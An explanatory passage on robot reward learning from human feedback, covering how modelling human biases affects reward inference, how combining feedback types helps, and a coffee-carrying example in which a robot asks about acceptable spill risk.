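Fitting β instead can compensate for some of these biases. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it reduced regret when people were short-sighted or judged a trajectory by its most intense moment, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about risks. For some extreme biases, all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well. With very short-sighted users, the model predicted their behaviour accurately but still couldn't identify the reward, so a good fit doesn't prove that the robot has understood what the person wants.

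Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, the study concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Some of that knowledge could come from tasks with a reward the robot already knows, as in calibration, where mistakes are easy to recognise. But people may behave differently in the real task, for example by being more careful with hot coffee than with a practice cup.

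Combining several kinds of input is useful when they don't share the same bias. For example, a person who can't reach across the table can still recognise a trajectory that does. Mehta and Losey therefore suggest that a robot could work out which kinds of input are biased, but they have not yet built this. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) expresses six kinds of feedback in the reward-rational choice framework, including ratings, corrections and descriptions. In a description, the user assigns a value directly to a type of situation or action, such as holding coffee over a laptop.

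To distinguish the two users who fear a spill, the robot could ask a question that states the risk: "Would you accept one spill in 20 trips to avoid the detour?" The user who had overestimated the risk would probably say yes, and the one who dreads spills would say no. Asking only which route they prefer would not tell them apart, because both would answer based on their existing beliefs about the risk. The robot must still assume that people believe the stated risk and answer sincerely, so this doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann.

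Until the user answers, the robot should take the detour. If it has misjudged the user, the detour gives them 0.5 fewer points per trip than the better route, while the short route could give them 1 point fewer. The robot will be this cautious only if it still considers both explanations possible, even after a hundred demonstrations of the same detour.
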